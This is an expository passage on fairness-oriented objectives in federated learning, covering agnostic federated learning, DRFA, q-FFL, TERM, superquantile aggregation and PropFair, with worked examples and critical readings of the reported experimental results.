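FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples. This makes sense if the people who will use the model resemble the people who supplied the data, but Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) argue in *Agnostic Federated Learning* that they often do not.

Their example has two kinds of phone. Software engineers and other technical people make up 70% of the owners of an expensive phone but only 5% of the owners of a cheap one. The server can reach many expensive phones and few cheap ones, but most of the model's users will have cheap ones. Suppose, for illustration, that expensive phones supply 90% of the training data but belong to 10% of the users. Technical people then supply about 64% of the data and make up about 12% of the users.

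If the server knew the true proportions, it could simply reweight the clients. Usually it does not know them, because whether a phone trains at all depends on when its owner charges it and on its connection. Mohri and colleagues therefore prepare the model for every possible mixture of clients. Let $\lambda_k$ be client $k$'s share of the population that the model will meet, so that the shares are non-negative and sum to one. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) minimises the loss under the least favourable mixture:

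$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k F_k(w),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures that the developer wants to guard against. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the maximum is just the largest local loss, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term and equals it when that client has all the weight. Guarding against every population is then the same as doing as well as possible for the worst-off client.

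In the earlier example of clients with 900 and 100 examples, whose losses are $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$, AFL moves the model from FedAvg's $w = 0.1$ to $w = 0.5$. The average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25, but changing the mixture of clients can no longer raise it.

### An example in which more data does not help

Could FedAvg's poor worst case simply be a symptom of too little data? Mohri and colleagues prove that it need not be. Their proof uses two clients of equal size whose inputs all look the same, so the model can only give one probability, $p$, to class 1 and the remainder to class 0. Client 1's examples always belong to class 1. Client 2's examples are half class 0 and half class 1. (The paper misprints client 1's distribution, but the calculation uses this one.)

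The loss is cross-entropy, the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to the right class. The two local losses are

$$F_1(p) = \log\frac{1}{p}, \qquad F_2(p) = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1}{p} + \tfrac12 \log\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Their average is $\tfrac34 \log\frac1p + \tfrac14 \log\frac{1}{1-p}$, which is lowest when $p$ equals the overall share of class 1, or ¾. Client 1 then has a loss of $\log\frac43$, and client 2 has

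$$\tfrac12\log\tfrac43 + \tfrac12\log 4 = \log\frac{4}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.837.$$

The minimax model has $p = ½$. Client 2's loss is lowest there, at $\log 2$, and client 1's loss is also $\log 2$. Raising $p$ increases client 2's loss and lowering it increases client 1's, so no other value has a smaller worst case.

| | $p$ | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
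| Averaging | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 | 0.837 |
| Minimax | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The worst-case loss differs by $\log(2/\sqrt3)$, about 0.144. This gap does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more of the same data would not close it.

However, client 2's loss falls by only 0.144, while client 1's rises by 0.405. Client 1's labels are entirely predictable, yet the model now gives them even odds. Client 2's labels are coin flips, so no model could get its loss below 0.693. The minimax objective depends only on the size of each loss, so it treats a client with unpredictable data just like a client whose data the model could fit better. Here it produces exactly the model that client 2 would have trained alone. A client with wrong labels could dominate the training in the same way. Always selecting the clients with the highest loss has the same weakness.

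Mohri and colleagues suggest one way to soften this. They subtract a penalty that grows as $\lambda$ moves away from the clients' shares of the data, $p_k$:

$$\min_w \max_\lambda \; \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w) \;-\; \kappa \sum_k \frac{(\lambda_k - p_k)^2}{p_k}.$$

The penalty, scaled by $\kappa$, is mainly there to stop the model from relying too heavily on clients with very few examples. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives plain AFL, and a very large $\kappa$ gives FedAvg. For the clients with 900 and 100 examples, $\kappa = 0.1$ gives $w \approx 0.29$, with losses of about 0.08 and 0.50. The formula also penalises complicated models.

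### The game between learner and adversary

Mohri and colleagues describe the minimax problem as a game in which a learner picks the model $w$ to minimize the weighted loss and an adversary picks the client weights $\lambda$ to maximize it. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. For the clients with 900 and 100 examples, the equilibrium is $w = 0.5$ with equal weights. Under those weights 0.5 is the best model, and at 0.5 the two clients' losses are equal, so the adversary gains nothing by shifting weight.

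Their algorithm lets both players take small steps at the same time:

1. The server estimates two gradients at the current $w$ and $\lambda$. The gradient for the model is the weighted sum $\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla F_k(w)$. The gradient for $\lambda_k$ is simply $F_k(w)$, client $k$'s current loss.
2. It moves $w$ a short step down its gradient. If the developer has limited the range of $w$, it then moves $w$ to the nearest allowed value.
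3. It moves $\lambda$ a short step up, which adds a multiple of each client's loss to that client's weight.
4. The new weights sum to more than one, so the server projects them back onto the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. In practice it subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any that would turn negative to zero.
5. After $T$ steps it returns the average of all the models along the way.

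The table below traces the same two clients, starting from FedAvg's solution and weights, with a step size of 0.1 for $w$ and 0.5 for $\lambda$.

| Step | $w$ | Weight on the small client | Large client's loss | Small client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
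| 10 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

In the first step the model does not move, because 0.1 is already the best model for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The small client's loss of 0.81 then gradually raises its weight, and the model shifts towards that client. By step 6 the two losses are nearly equal, but almost all the weight is on the small client, so the model overshoots to 0.74. The large client's loss is then larger, so its weight rises again. In this example the swings die down and the model settles at 0.5. They may not in general, so the algorithm returns an average.

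The guarantee requires bounded gradients, a bounded range for $w$ and a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Under these conditions, the expected worst-case loss of the averaged model after $T$ steps exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The conference version by Mohri and colleagues adds an algorithm with a faster rate, $\log T / T$, for strongly convex losses. Neither result covers neural networks, although the experiments include one.

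At each step, the server can take one example from every client and weight the gradients by $\lambda$, which is accurate but requires $K$ gradient computations. It can also pick a single client with probability $\lambda_k$ and use one example from it, which requires only one gradient computation but is noisier when the clients differ a lot.

### What the experiments found

Mohri and colleagues tested AFL on three datasets, each split into two or three "domains" that served as clients. They trained with $\Lambda$ containing every mixture of the domains. The preprint and the conference paper report the same numerical results.

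The first dataset is Adult, a set of 32,561 census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the domains are the 413 people with a doctorate and the 32,148 without one. The model is logistic regression, and the figures are average test accuracies over 50 runs:

| Trained on | Everyone | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate holders only | 53.4% | 73.6% | 53.1% |
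| People without a doctorate only | 82.2% | 69.5% | 82.3% |
| All records, pooled | 82.1% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| All records, with AFL | 80.1% | 71.5% | 80.2% |

AFL gained 1.9 points for the doctorate holders and lost 2.0 points for everyone else. Since only about one person in a hundred has a doctorate, that comes to more than 80 extra mistakes about other people for every mistake avoided about a doctorate holder. This tradeoff is worthwhile if most of the model's users have doctorates, but not if they resemble the people in the census. The worst-off client in AFL's sense also need not be disadvantaged in any ordinary sense, since doctorate holders are worst-off here because they are harder to predict from these records.

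The second experiment used the three kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST that a simple classifier confuses most, with one kind per domain. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.5% on shirts, the hardest kind, and fell from 87.8% to 87.6% on pullovers and from 86.2% to 84.9% on T-shirts. Overall accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.3%, so protecting the worst-off domain does not always lower average accuracy. But accuracy on shirts varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, so a single run could easily show no gain.

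The third experiment was closest to a real federated application. A phone keyboard has to predict words in both chats and longer documents, so Mohri and colleagues combined about 300,000 sentences of film dialogue with about 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of written text. They trained a small neural network to predict the next word and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

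| Trained on | Everything | Documents | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 415.0 | 84.0 | 615.8 |
| Conversation only | 109.0 | 1,138.8 | 61.0 |
| Both, pooled | 68.2 | 97.0 | 62.5 |
| Both, with AFL | 80.0 | 86.3 | 78.5 |

AFL cut the worst perplexity from 97.0 to 86.3, close to the 84.0 of a model trained on documents alone. But perplexity on conversation rose by 16, and overall perplexity rose from 68.2 to 80.0. A developer who expects people to use the keyboard mostly for chatting would do better with the pooled model.

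All three experiments have very few domains, and none tests client dropout or thousands of clients. They show that AFL can improve results for the hardest domain, but the losses in the other domains range from almost nothing to more than the hardest domain gains.

### Good-intent fairness

The domains can also be groups of people. If each $F_k$ is the average loss on one protected group, the same objective minimises the largest loss of any group. Mohri and colleagues call an algorithm with this aim a good-intent fairness algorithm. It is meant to avoid fitting the model to some groups at the expense of others. In the conference version, they connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's maxmin principle, which ranks arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them.

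The conference version also describes the principle as equal loss for every group, but AFL only minimizes the largest loss. If one group's data are inherently noisier, its loss may stay the highest at the optimum while the other groups have much lower losses.

Mohri and colleagues add that the method avoids making other groups worse off when it can do so without changing the worst-off group's loss. The objective does not guarantee this. Suppose one model gives two groups losses of 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Both have a maximum loss of 0.5, so AFL's objective ranks them equally, although the first is better for one group and no worse for the other. To rule out models like the second, a developer would need a further rule for choosing among models with the same maximum loss.

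*Agnostic Federated Learning* explicitly states a more serious limit: AFL addresses bias from the training procedure but not bias in the data. Training can introduce bias when, for instance, a developer trains an image classifier mostly on pictures of people of certain races and it fits the others badly. By contrast, if a company has consistently paid women less than men with the same education, a model that predicts lower salaries for women will match the records well. The women's loss will be low, so AFL will not correct these predictions. Good-intent fairness therefore means fitting each group's records about as well as the worst case allows, even if those records are unjust.

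The worst-group loss does not directly measure the fairness gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the model gives them a favourable prediction. Training to reduce this loss can narrow or widen the gap.

### Making it affordable for millions of phones

The original algorithm updates $\lambda$ after every training step, so the clients and the server must communicate each time. In *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimate that this would take a few hundred thousand rounds, whereas phone applications usually allow 500 to 10,000. Giving every phone its own weight is also a problem, because each phone holds too little data to show whether its high loss is meaningful.

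Their method, AgnosticFedAvg, puts the weights on a few domains instead. A domain can be a cluster of clients, such as all phones in one country, or a type of data that many clients hold, such as emails. One round goes like this:

1. The server divides each domain's weight $\lambda_i$ by the average number of examples from that domain in recent rounds. The result, $\alpha_i$, is how much one example from domain $i$ should count.
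2. It picks clients at random and sends them the model and the $\alpha$ values.
3. Each client counts its examples and adds up its loss in each domain. It then trains for many steps, as in FedAvg, but with each example weighted by its $\alpha_i$.
4. The clients return their models, counts and losses through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the totals.
5. The server averages the models, weighting each by the total weight of its client's examples, and updates the domain weights by $\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i e^{\gamma L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the average loss in domain $i$ and $\gamma$ is a step size. It then rescales them to sum to one.

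This update multiplies the weights instead of using the earlier addition and projection. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, losses of 0.01 and 0.81 and $\gamma = 1$, the new weights are about 0.80 and 0.20. With three domains, each client exchanges only 12 more numbers per round, on top of a model with perhaps millions of parameters. The server never learns which domain a phone belongs to and needs no record of individual phones.

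Ro and colleagues tested this on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, on a live Spanish keyboard with 1.5 million participating phones, and on handwritten characters from school students and census workers. They compared it each time with FedAvg trained on all the data and FedAvg trained only on the hardest domain. They measured perplexity, where lower is better, in the first two tests and accuracy in the third.

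| Domain | FedAvg, all data | FedAvg, hardest domain only | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow: answers | 53.1 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow: questions | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Keyboard: Argentina | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Keyboard: other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| Keyboard: United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| Handwriting: students | 82.6% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
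| Handwriting: census workers | 86.3% | 75.1% | 84.9% |

Ro and colleagues stress the gains on the hardest domain, which are real in all three tests. On handwriting the method worked as intended, raising the students' accuracy from 82.6% to 85.7% while lowering the census workers' by only 1.4 points, to 84.9%. The results of the two language tests are weaker when judged by the worst domain after training. On Stack Overflow the worst-domain perplexity improved only slightly, from 53.1 to 52.7, while perplexity on questions rose by more than 9. The gap between the domains closed mainly because questions, the easier domain, got worse.

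On the keyboard task, Argentina improved by 2.6, but the other Latin American countries went from 50.5 to 60.6, which is worse than Argentina had been under FedAvg. The objective is meant to help the worst-off domain, but that domain ended up worse off than under FedAvg. Ro and colleagues compare these losses with the Argentina-only model, which did even worse. They do not explain the result, but the weights may have moved too far towards Argentina and not moved back in time. A developer should check every domain after training, not only the one that was hardest beforehand.

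### Keeping a weight for every client

With a few dozen hospitals, a separate weight for each client is practical. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, kept the client weights and reduced the number of rounds. Their method, DRFA, works as follows:

1. The server draws $m$ clients with probabilities $\lambda_k$, so clients with high weights come up more often. It also picks one of the round's $\tau$ local steps at random.
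2. Each chosen client trains for $\tau$ steps. It returns its final model and a snapshot, the model as it stood at the randomly picked step.
3. The server takes a plain average of the final models, which becomes the next model, and a separate average of the snapshots.
4. It sends the averaged snapshot to $m$ clients drawn with equal chances, and they report their losses on it.
5. It raises the weights in proportion to these losses, multiplied by $\tau$, and projects them onto the simplex.

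AFL would have updated the weights at each of the $\tau$ steps using the losses at that step. The server cannot observe all of these losses, so it uses the snapshot to estimate their sum. The loss at one randomly chosen step, multiplied by $\tau$, equals this sum on average, so the estimate is unbiased, but its variance grows with $\tau^2$.

Step 1 resembles power-of-choice, which also favours clients with high losses. But power-of-choice is a heuristic for speeding up training, and its final model depends on how the server selects clients, whereas DRFA derives its selection probabilities from an explicit objective.

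For convex losses, Deng and colleagues prove that DRFA's error is of order $T^{-3/8}$ after $T$ local steps, using about $T^{3/4}$ rounds. AFL's error is of order $T^{-1/2}$, using $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants, 65,536 steps would take AFL 65,536 rounds for an error of 1/256, and DRFA 4,096 rounds for an error of 1/64. AFL would also reach an error of 1/64 if it stopped after 4,096 rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DRFA needs fewer rounds than AFL for a given accuracy, except perhaps by a constant factor.

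Deng and colleagues tested DRFA by giving each of ten clients one kind of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and counting the rounds until accuracy on the worst kind reached 50%. DRFA, with ten local steps per round, needed fewer rounds and less time than AFL, although AFL needed fewer training steps. DRFA also beat q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients with high losses but doesn't focus only on the worst case. Plain FedAvg had not reached 50% after 300 rounds. DRFA's overall accuracy over the first 100 rounds was about the same as FedAvg's. However, each DRFA round needs two exchanges of messages, and the 50% target doesn't show how the methods compare once they are fully trained.

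### Why many local steps can miss the target

Local steps cause a further problem because clients drift towards their own best models between messages to the server. Take two clients with equal weights and losses $w^2$ and $4(w-1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0.8$. If both clients start there and take one small gradient step, the first moves down and the second moves up by the same amount, so the average stays at 0.8. If they train until they stop improving, they return 0 and 1, and the server's average is 0.5.

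*A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (Sun and Wei, 2022) shows that when clients take several descent and ascent steps between rounds of communication, minimax training with a constant step size can settle at a point that isn't the minimax solution. This can happen even when every client uses all its data at each step. Shrinking the step size over time removes the error but slows training.

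Sun and Wei's remedy adds a correction to each local step. At the start of a round, the server averages the clients' gradients and sends the average back. Each client then adds this average minus its own starting gradient to every step it takes. In the example at $w = 0.8$, the clients' gradients are 1.6 and −1.6 and the average is 0, so the correction cancels both moves and the model does not change. Sun and Wei prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor every round. Their proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex for the learner and strongly concave for the adversary, so it must curve in both the model's parameters and $\lambda$. AFL's objective is linear in $\lambda$, so the guarantee does not cover it without some change, such as a penalty on $\lambda$.

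### Unknown clients and unreliable samples

*FedeRage* (2026) proves an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds for convex losses when the server does not know how likely each client is to be available. The paper calls the algorithm "agnostic FedAvg", but "agnostic" here refers to this unknown availability. The theorem covers what the paper calls the risk-neutral case and gives no protection to the worst-off client.

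Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, keep the worst-case mixture and add a second kind of caution. AFL trusts each client's sample to represent that client, which is risky for a client with 25 examples. Their method, BiDRO-FedAvg, replaces each training example $\zeta$ with the most damaging example nearby:

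$$f_k(w, \zeta) = \max_{\xi} \big[\, \ell(w; \xi) - \rho_k\, \lVert \xi - \zeta \rVert^2 \,\big].$$

The penalty $\rho_k$, which can differ between clients, limits how far the substitute $\xi$ can move from the real example. A smaller $\rho_k$ allows larger moves and so makes training more cautious. The rest of the method follows DRFA, drawing clients according to their weights and using a random snapshot. Its proven error is of order $T^{-3/8}$, the same as DRFA's, but the proof allows fewer local steps between messages, so the method needs more rounds. For 65,536 steps it needs about 16,384 rounds, compared with 4,096 for DRFA.

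Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated data on demand for a product in six markets, from emerging to "volatile late". The emerging market supplied 60% of the training examples and the late market 2.5%. After training, the shares were reversed, and the features of most markets shifted slightly. This matches the example of the expensive and cheap phones, but with known numbers. The table gives the average squared error over ten repetitions, weighted by the new shares. In one setup every client took part after every step, and in the other every method had 2,187 rounds.

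| Method | Every client, every step | Same number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0352 | 0.0321 |
| AFL | 0.0148 | 0.0157 |
| DRFA | 0.0148 | 0.0146 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | 0.0136 | 0.0133 |

Guarding against the worst mixture reduced error by more than half compared with FedAvg. Also guarding against unrepresentative samples reduced it by a further 8 or 9% relative to DRFA, but this second gain is much less certain because it is smaller than the variation between repetitions (about 0.002 to 0.003).

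Liu and colleagues also varied how far the mixture of markets shifted from the training mixture toward its reverse. With no shift, FedAvg had the lowest error of all the methods. BiDRO-FedAvg had the lowest error only once the mixture had shifted at least halfway, or about five-eighths of the way when every method ran for the same number of rounds.

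## Objectives between the average and the worst-off client

AFL minimises the largest client loss, regardless of the others. Suppose one model gives three clients losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and another gives all three a loss of 0.79. The second model is better under AFL because its largest loss is 0.01 lower, although its average loss is 0.79 rather than 0.47. FedAvg has the opposite fault. If the three clients are equally large, its objective improves however much the third client's loss rises, as long as the other two losses fall by slightly more in total.

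Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call AFL's objective rigid for this reason. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, add that AFL may do badly on new data when the worst-off client has few examples.

### Raising each loss to a power

Li and colleagues' alternative, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), raises each client's loss to a power before averaging:

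$$\min_w \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

The developer chooses $q \ge 0$, and $q = 0$ gives FedAvg's objective. The idea comes from wireless networks, where operators use a similar formula, α-fairness, to balance total traffic against service to users with poor connections.

To see what the power does, differentiate one client's term. The chain rule brings down a factor of $q+1$, which cancels the denominator:

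$$\nabla \Big[\frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k^{q+1}\Big] = p_k\, F_k^{q}\, \nabla F_k .$$

Each client's gradient keeps its direction, but its weight is now proportional to $p_k F_k^q$ instead of $p_k$. For three clients of equal size, the shares of the total weight are:

| $q$ | Client with loss 0.2 | Client with loss 0.4 | Client with loss 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
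| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

Raising $q$ by 1 doubles the third client's weight relative to the second's, because the third client's loss is twice as large. The weights change during training, so a client loses influence as its loss falls.

As $q$ grows, the objective approaches AFL's. Taking the $(q+1)$-th root of $\sum_k p_k F_k^{q+1}$ does not change which model is best, and it returns the result to the scale of the losses. For the three clients, the root is 0.47 at $q=0$, 0.53 at $q=1$, 0.72 at $q=10$ and 0.79 at $q=100$, approaching the largest loss, 0.8.

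The earlier example, with clients of 900 and 100 examples and losses $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$, shows what lies in between:

| Objective | $w$ | Large client's loss | Small client's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg ($q=0$) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| q-FFL, $q=2$ | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| AFL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With $q=1$, the small client's loss falls by more than 40% and the average loss rises by 0.05. AFL raises the average loss by three times as much.

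Li and colleagues also prove that, when all clients count equally, the variance of the losses is no higher at $q=1$ than at $q=0$. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The $q=1$ model minimizes the mean of the squares and the $q=0$ model minimizes the mean, so moving from $q=0$ to $q=1$ cannot raise the first term or lower the second. Some of the fall in variance can therefore come from a higher average loss.

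### How q-FedAvg sets its step size

Training with $q > 0$ is harder than FedAvg because $F_k^{q+1}$ is not an average over a client's examples, so ordinary training on small batches does not minimise it. The right step size also changes with $q$, so a developer comparing several values of $q$ would have to tune it again for each one.

Li and colleagues' solution to the second problem starts from $L$, a bound on how quickly the gradient of $F_k$ can change. A step of size $1/L$ is safe. Differentiating $F^q \nabla F$ once more, with the product rule, gives the corresponding bound for the powered loss:

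$$L_q(w) = L\,F(w)^q + q\,F(w)^{q-1}\,\lVert \nabla F(w)\rVert^2 .$$

The developer tunes the step size once, at $q=0$, takes its inverse as $L$, and uses the formula for every other $q$. One round of their algorithm, q-FedAvg, goes like this:

1. The server draws clients with probabilities $p_k$ and sends them the model $w_t$.
2. Each client measures its loss $F_k(w_t)$ and then trains on its own data as in FedAvg, reaching a local model $\bar w_k$.
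3. It treats the distance travelled as if it were a gradient, $g_k = L(w_t - \bar w_k)$, and computes $\Delta_k = F_k^q\, g_k$ and $h_k = q F_k^{q-1} \lVert g_k \rVert^2 + L F_k^q$.
4. The server updates the model to $w_{t+1} = w_t - \sum_k \Delta_k \big/ \sum_k h_k$.

At $q=0$, the last step is a plain average of the local models. Now suppose $q=1$, $L=2$, the model is at 0.1, and the server draws only the small client, whose local training reaches its optimum at 1. Then $g = -1.8$, $\Delta = 0.81 \times (-1.8) = -1.458$ and $h = 3.24 + 1.62 = 4.86$, so the model moves by 0.3, to 0.4, whereas FedAvg would have moved it to 1.

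The server needs only the two sums, so q-FedAvg could run under secure aggregation. But using the distance travelled in place of a gradient is a heuristic, and Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues (2021) noted in *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* that nobody had proved q-FFL's training methods converge. In Li and colleagues' tests, q-FedAvg usually needed fewer rounds than a version without local training, except on a synthetic dataset, where they suspect that the models of very different clients drifted too far apart between messages.

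### What q-FFL gains and what it costs

Researchers usually judge these methods by average accuracy and two other measures. One is the variance of accuracy across clients, in squared percentage points, or its square root, the standard deviation. The other is worst-tenth accuracy, the average accuracy across the 10% of clients for which the model is least accurate. Variance alone can mislead. Three clients with accuracies of 60% each have a variance of zero, while three with 90%, 80% and 70% have a variance of 67, even though every client in the second set is better off.

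Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with FedAvg's objective on four datasets: synthetic data on 100 clients, readings from 23 vehicle sensors, tweets from 1,101 accounts and lines from 31 speaking roles in Shakespeare.

| Dataset | $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 724 |
| | 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100% | 472 |
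| Vehicle | 0 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 291 |
| | 5 | 87.7% | 69.9% | 94.0% | 48 |
| Tweets | 0 | 65.1% | 15.9% | 100% | 697 |
| | 1 | 66.5% | 23.0% | 100% | 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0 | 51.1% | 39.7% | 72.9% | 82 |
| | 0.001 | 52.1% | 42.1% | 69.0% | 54 |

The Vehicle result is the most impressive. The worst tenth, which is only two or three sensors, gained 27 points, while the best tenth lost less than 2 and the average hardly changed. On the synthetic data, the worst tenth gained 12 points while the average fell by 1.8.

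The other two results are weaker than they look. An account in the tweet data has about 53 tweets on average, and a tenth of them were used for testing, so each account's accuracy is measured on about five tweets. Even if the model were equally good for every account, chance would produce a variance of around 450. Most of the variance in both rows is probably noise, and some accounts will score 0% or 100% whichever model is used. For Shakespeare, $q = 0.001$ barely changes the weights, since a client with four times another's loss gets only 0.14% more weight. The gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and if it is real, it more likely comes from the changed step sizes than from the reweighting.

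Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with AFL on the Adult census records from AFL's own experiments:

| Objective | Everyone | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg's ($q=0$) | 83.2% | 69.9% | 83.3% |
| AFL | 82.5% | 73.0% | 82.6% |
| q-FFL, $q=0.01$ | 82.6% | 74.1% | 82.7% |
| q-FFL, $q=2$ | 82.3% | 74.4% | 82.4% |

q-FFL beats AFL for the worst-off client, which is odd because AFL optimises for that client directly. Li and colleagues suspect that AFL's objective is harder to train because its gradient jumps whenever a different client becomes the worst-off. The gap between the two methods is also smaller than AFL's variation between runs, which is 2.2 points. With $q=0.01$, a client with twice the loss gets only 0.7% more weight, which can hardly explain q-FFL's four-point gain over FedAvg. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the way each method weighted the two clients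 by size, probably accounts for most of that gain. The Adult results are therefore weak evidence for q-FFL's reweighting.

### Choosing how much fairness to ask for

No formula gives the right $q$. Li and colleagues tried nine values from 0.001 to 15 and measured each on validation data that clients had set aside from training. They kept the value that reduced variance most without changing average accuracy by more than 1%. Average accuracy barely changes in their results partly because this rule excludes any value that lowers it much. The 1% limit is a judgement about how much the majority should give up, and another developer could reasonably choose a different one.

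Their synthetic data show why some limit is necessary:

| $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 724 |
| 0.1 | 81.1% | 22.1% | 100% | 666 |
| 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100% | 472 |
| 2 | 74.7% | 32.2% | 99.9% | 410 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 94.3% | 369 |

Going from $q=1$ to $q=5$ lowers the variance by another 103 but does not improve accuracy for the worst tenth of clients. The clients become more equal because the others get worse. A developer who looked only at variance would choose $q=5$ and lose almost 12 points of average accuracy compared with $q=1$.

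The developer can also train several models with different values of $q$ in parallel and let each client keep whichever does best on its own validation data. On Vehicle this gave an average accuracy of 88.5%, with 70.0% for the worst tenth of clients and 95.8% for the best tenth, which matched or beat $q=0$ and $q=5$ on all three figures. This takes no extra rounds, but clients must train and transmit every model.

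### Tilting, capping and bargaining

Other objectives also shift weight towards high losses, with different rules for how much. Tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM), which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) study in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, uses an exponential instead of a power. Applied to clients, it is

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{t} \log \Big( \sum_k p_k\, e^{t F_k(w)} \Big),$$

and client $k$'s weight is proportional to $p_k e^{tF_k}$. As $t$ approaches 0 this becomes the average, and as $t$ grows it becomes the largest loss. A negative $t$ does the reverse and plays down high losses, which helps when they come from wrong labels. TERM was designed for ordinary, centralised training, and *FedTilt* (2025) builds a federated method on it that aims for robustness as well as fairness.

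TERM's client weights depend on the differences between losses, while q-FFL's depend on their ratios. If the three clients' losses were 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 instead of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, TERM's weights would stay the same, but the third client's weight under q-FFL with $q=1$ would drop from 0.57 to 0.41. If all three losses doubled, q-FFL's weights would stay the same and TERM's would become more unequal. A value of $q$ or $t$ that works for one task may therefore be much too large or too small for another.

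Pillutla and colleagues minimise the average loss of the worst fraction $\theta$ of clients, a quantity called the superquantile. With $\theta = 0.1$, this is the average loss of the worst tenth, so the objective closely matches the usual measure. An equivalent definition takes the worst mixture of the $n$ clients, as AFL does, but caps each client's weight:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k F_k(w) \quad \text{with} \quad \lambda_k \le \frac{1}{\theta n}.$$

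If $\theta = 1$, the cap is $1/n$, which forces equal weights. If $\theta$ is $1/n$ or less, one client can take all the weight and the objective is AFL's. With three clients and $\theta = 2/3$, the cap is one half, so the clients with losses 0.4 and 0.8 get half the weight each and the best-served client gets none. The training algorithm, Δ-FL, works as follows:

1. The server draws a sample of clients at random and sends them the model.
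2. Each client measures its loss. Together they estimate the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\theta$ of the sample from the rest, using noisy counts so that the server does not learn any one client's loss.
3. The clients train as in FedAvg. Those with losses under the threshold set their own weight to zero.
4. The server averages the models of the remaining clients.

As with DRFA, the preference for high-loss clients follows from a stated objective. Δ-FL has a convergence proof that covers neural networks, but for a slightly different objective, because the worst tenth of the sampled clients does not, on average, have the same loss as the worst tenth of all clients. This gap shrinks as the sample grows. Small values of $\theta$ also make training noisier, since with 50 clients per round and $\theta=0.1$, only five clients' updates count. In Pillutla and colleagues' experiments,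 Δ-FL lowered the highest client errors and kept the average error competitive, with particular gains for clients with little data. They propose training one model for each of several values of $\theta$ and letting clients choose, much as with $q$.

Proportional fairness compares gains and losses in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues give each client a utility $u_k = M - F_k$, where $M$ is a number larger than any loss, and maximise $\sum_k p_k \log u_k$. With equal weights, this is the same as maximising the product of the utilities, which is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. Their algorithm, PropFair, minimises

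$$-\sum_k p_k \log\big(M - F_k(w)\big),$$

which gives client $k$ a weight proportional to $p_k/(M - F_k)$. Let $M = 1$, so that the three clients' utilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Raising the last from 0.2 to 0.22 is a gain of 10%, which justifies lowering the first from 0.8 to 0.73, a loss of just under 9%. FedAvg would reject this exchange, because the loss in absolute terms is more than three times the gain. A client whose loss comes close to $M$ would get an enormous weight, so PropFair replaces the logarithm with a straight line near that point. A larger $M$ brings the weights closer to FedAvg's.

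The weights for the same three clients under each rule are:
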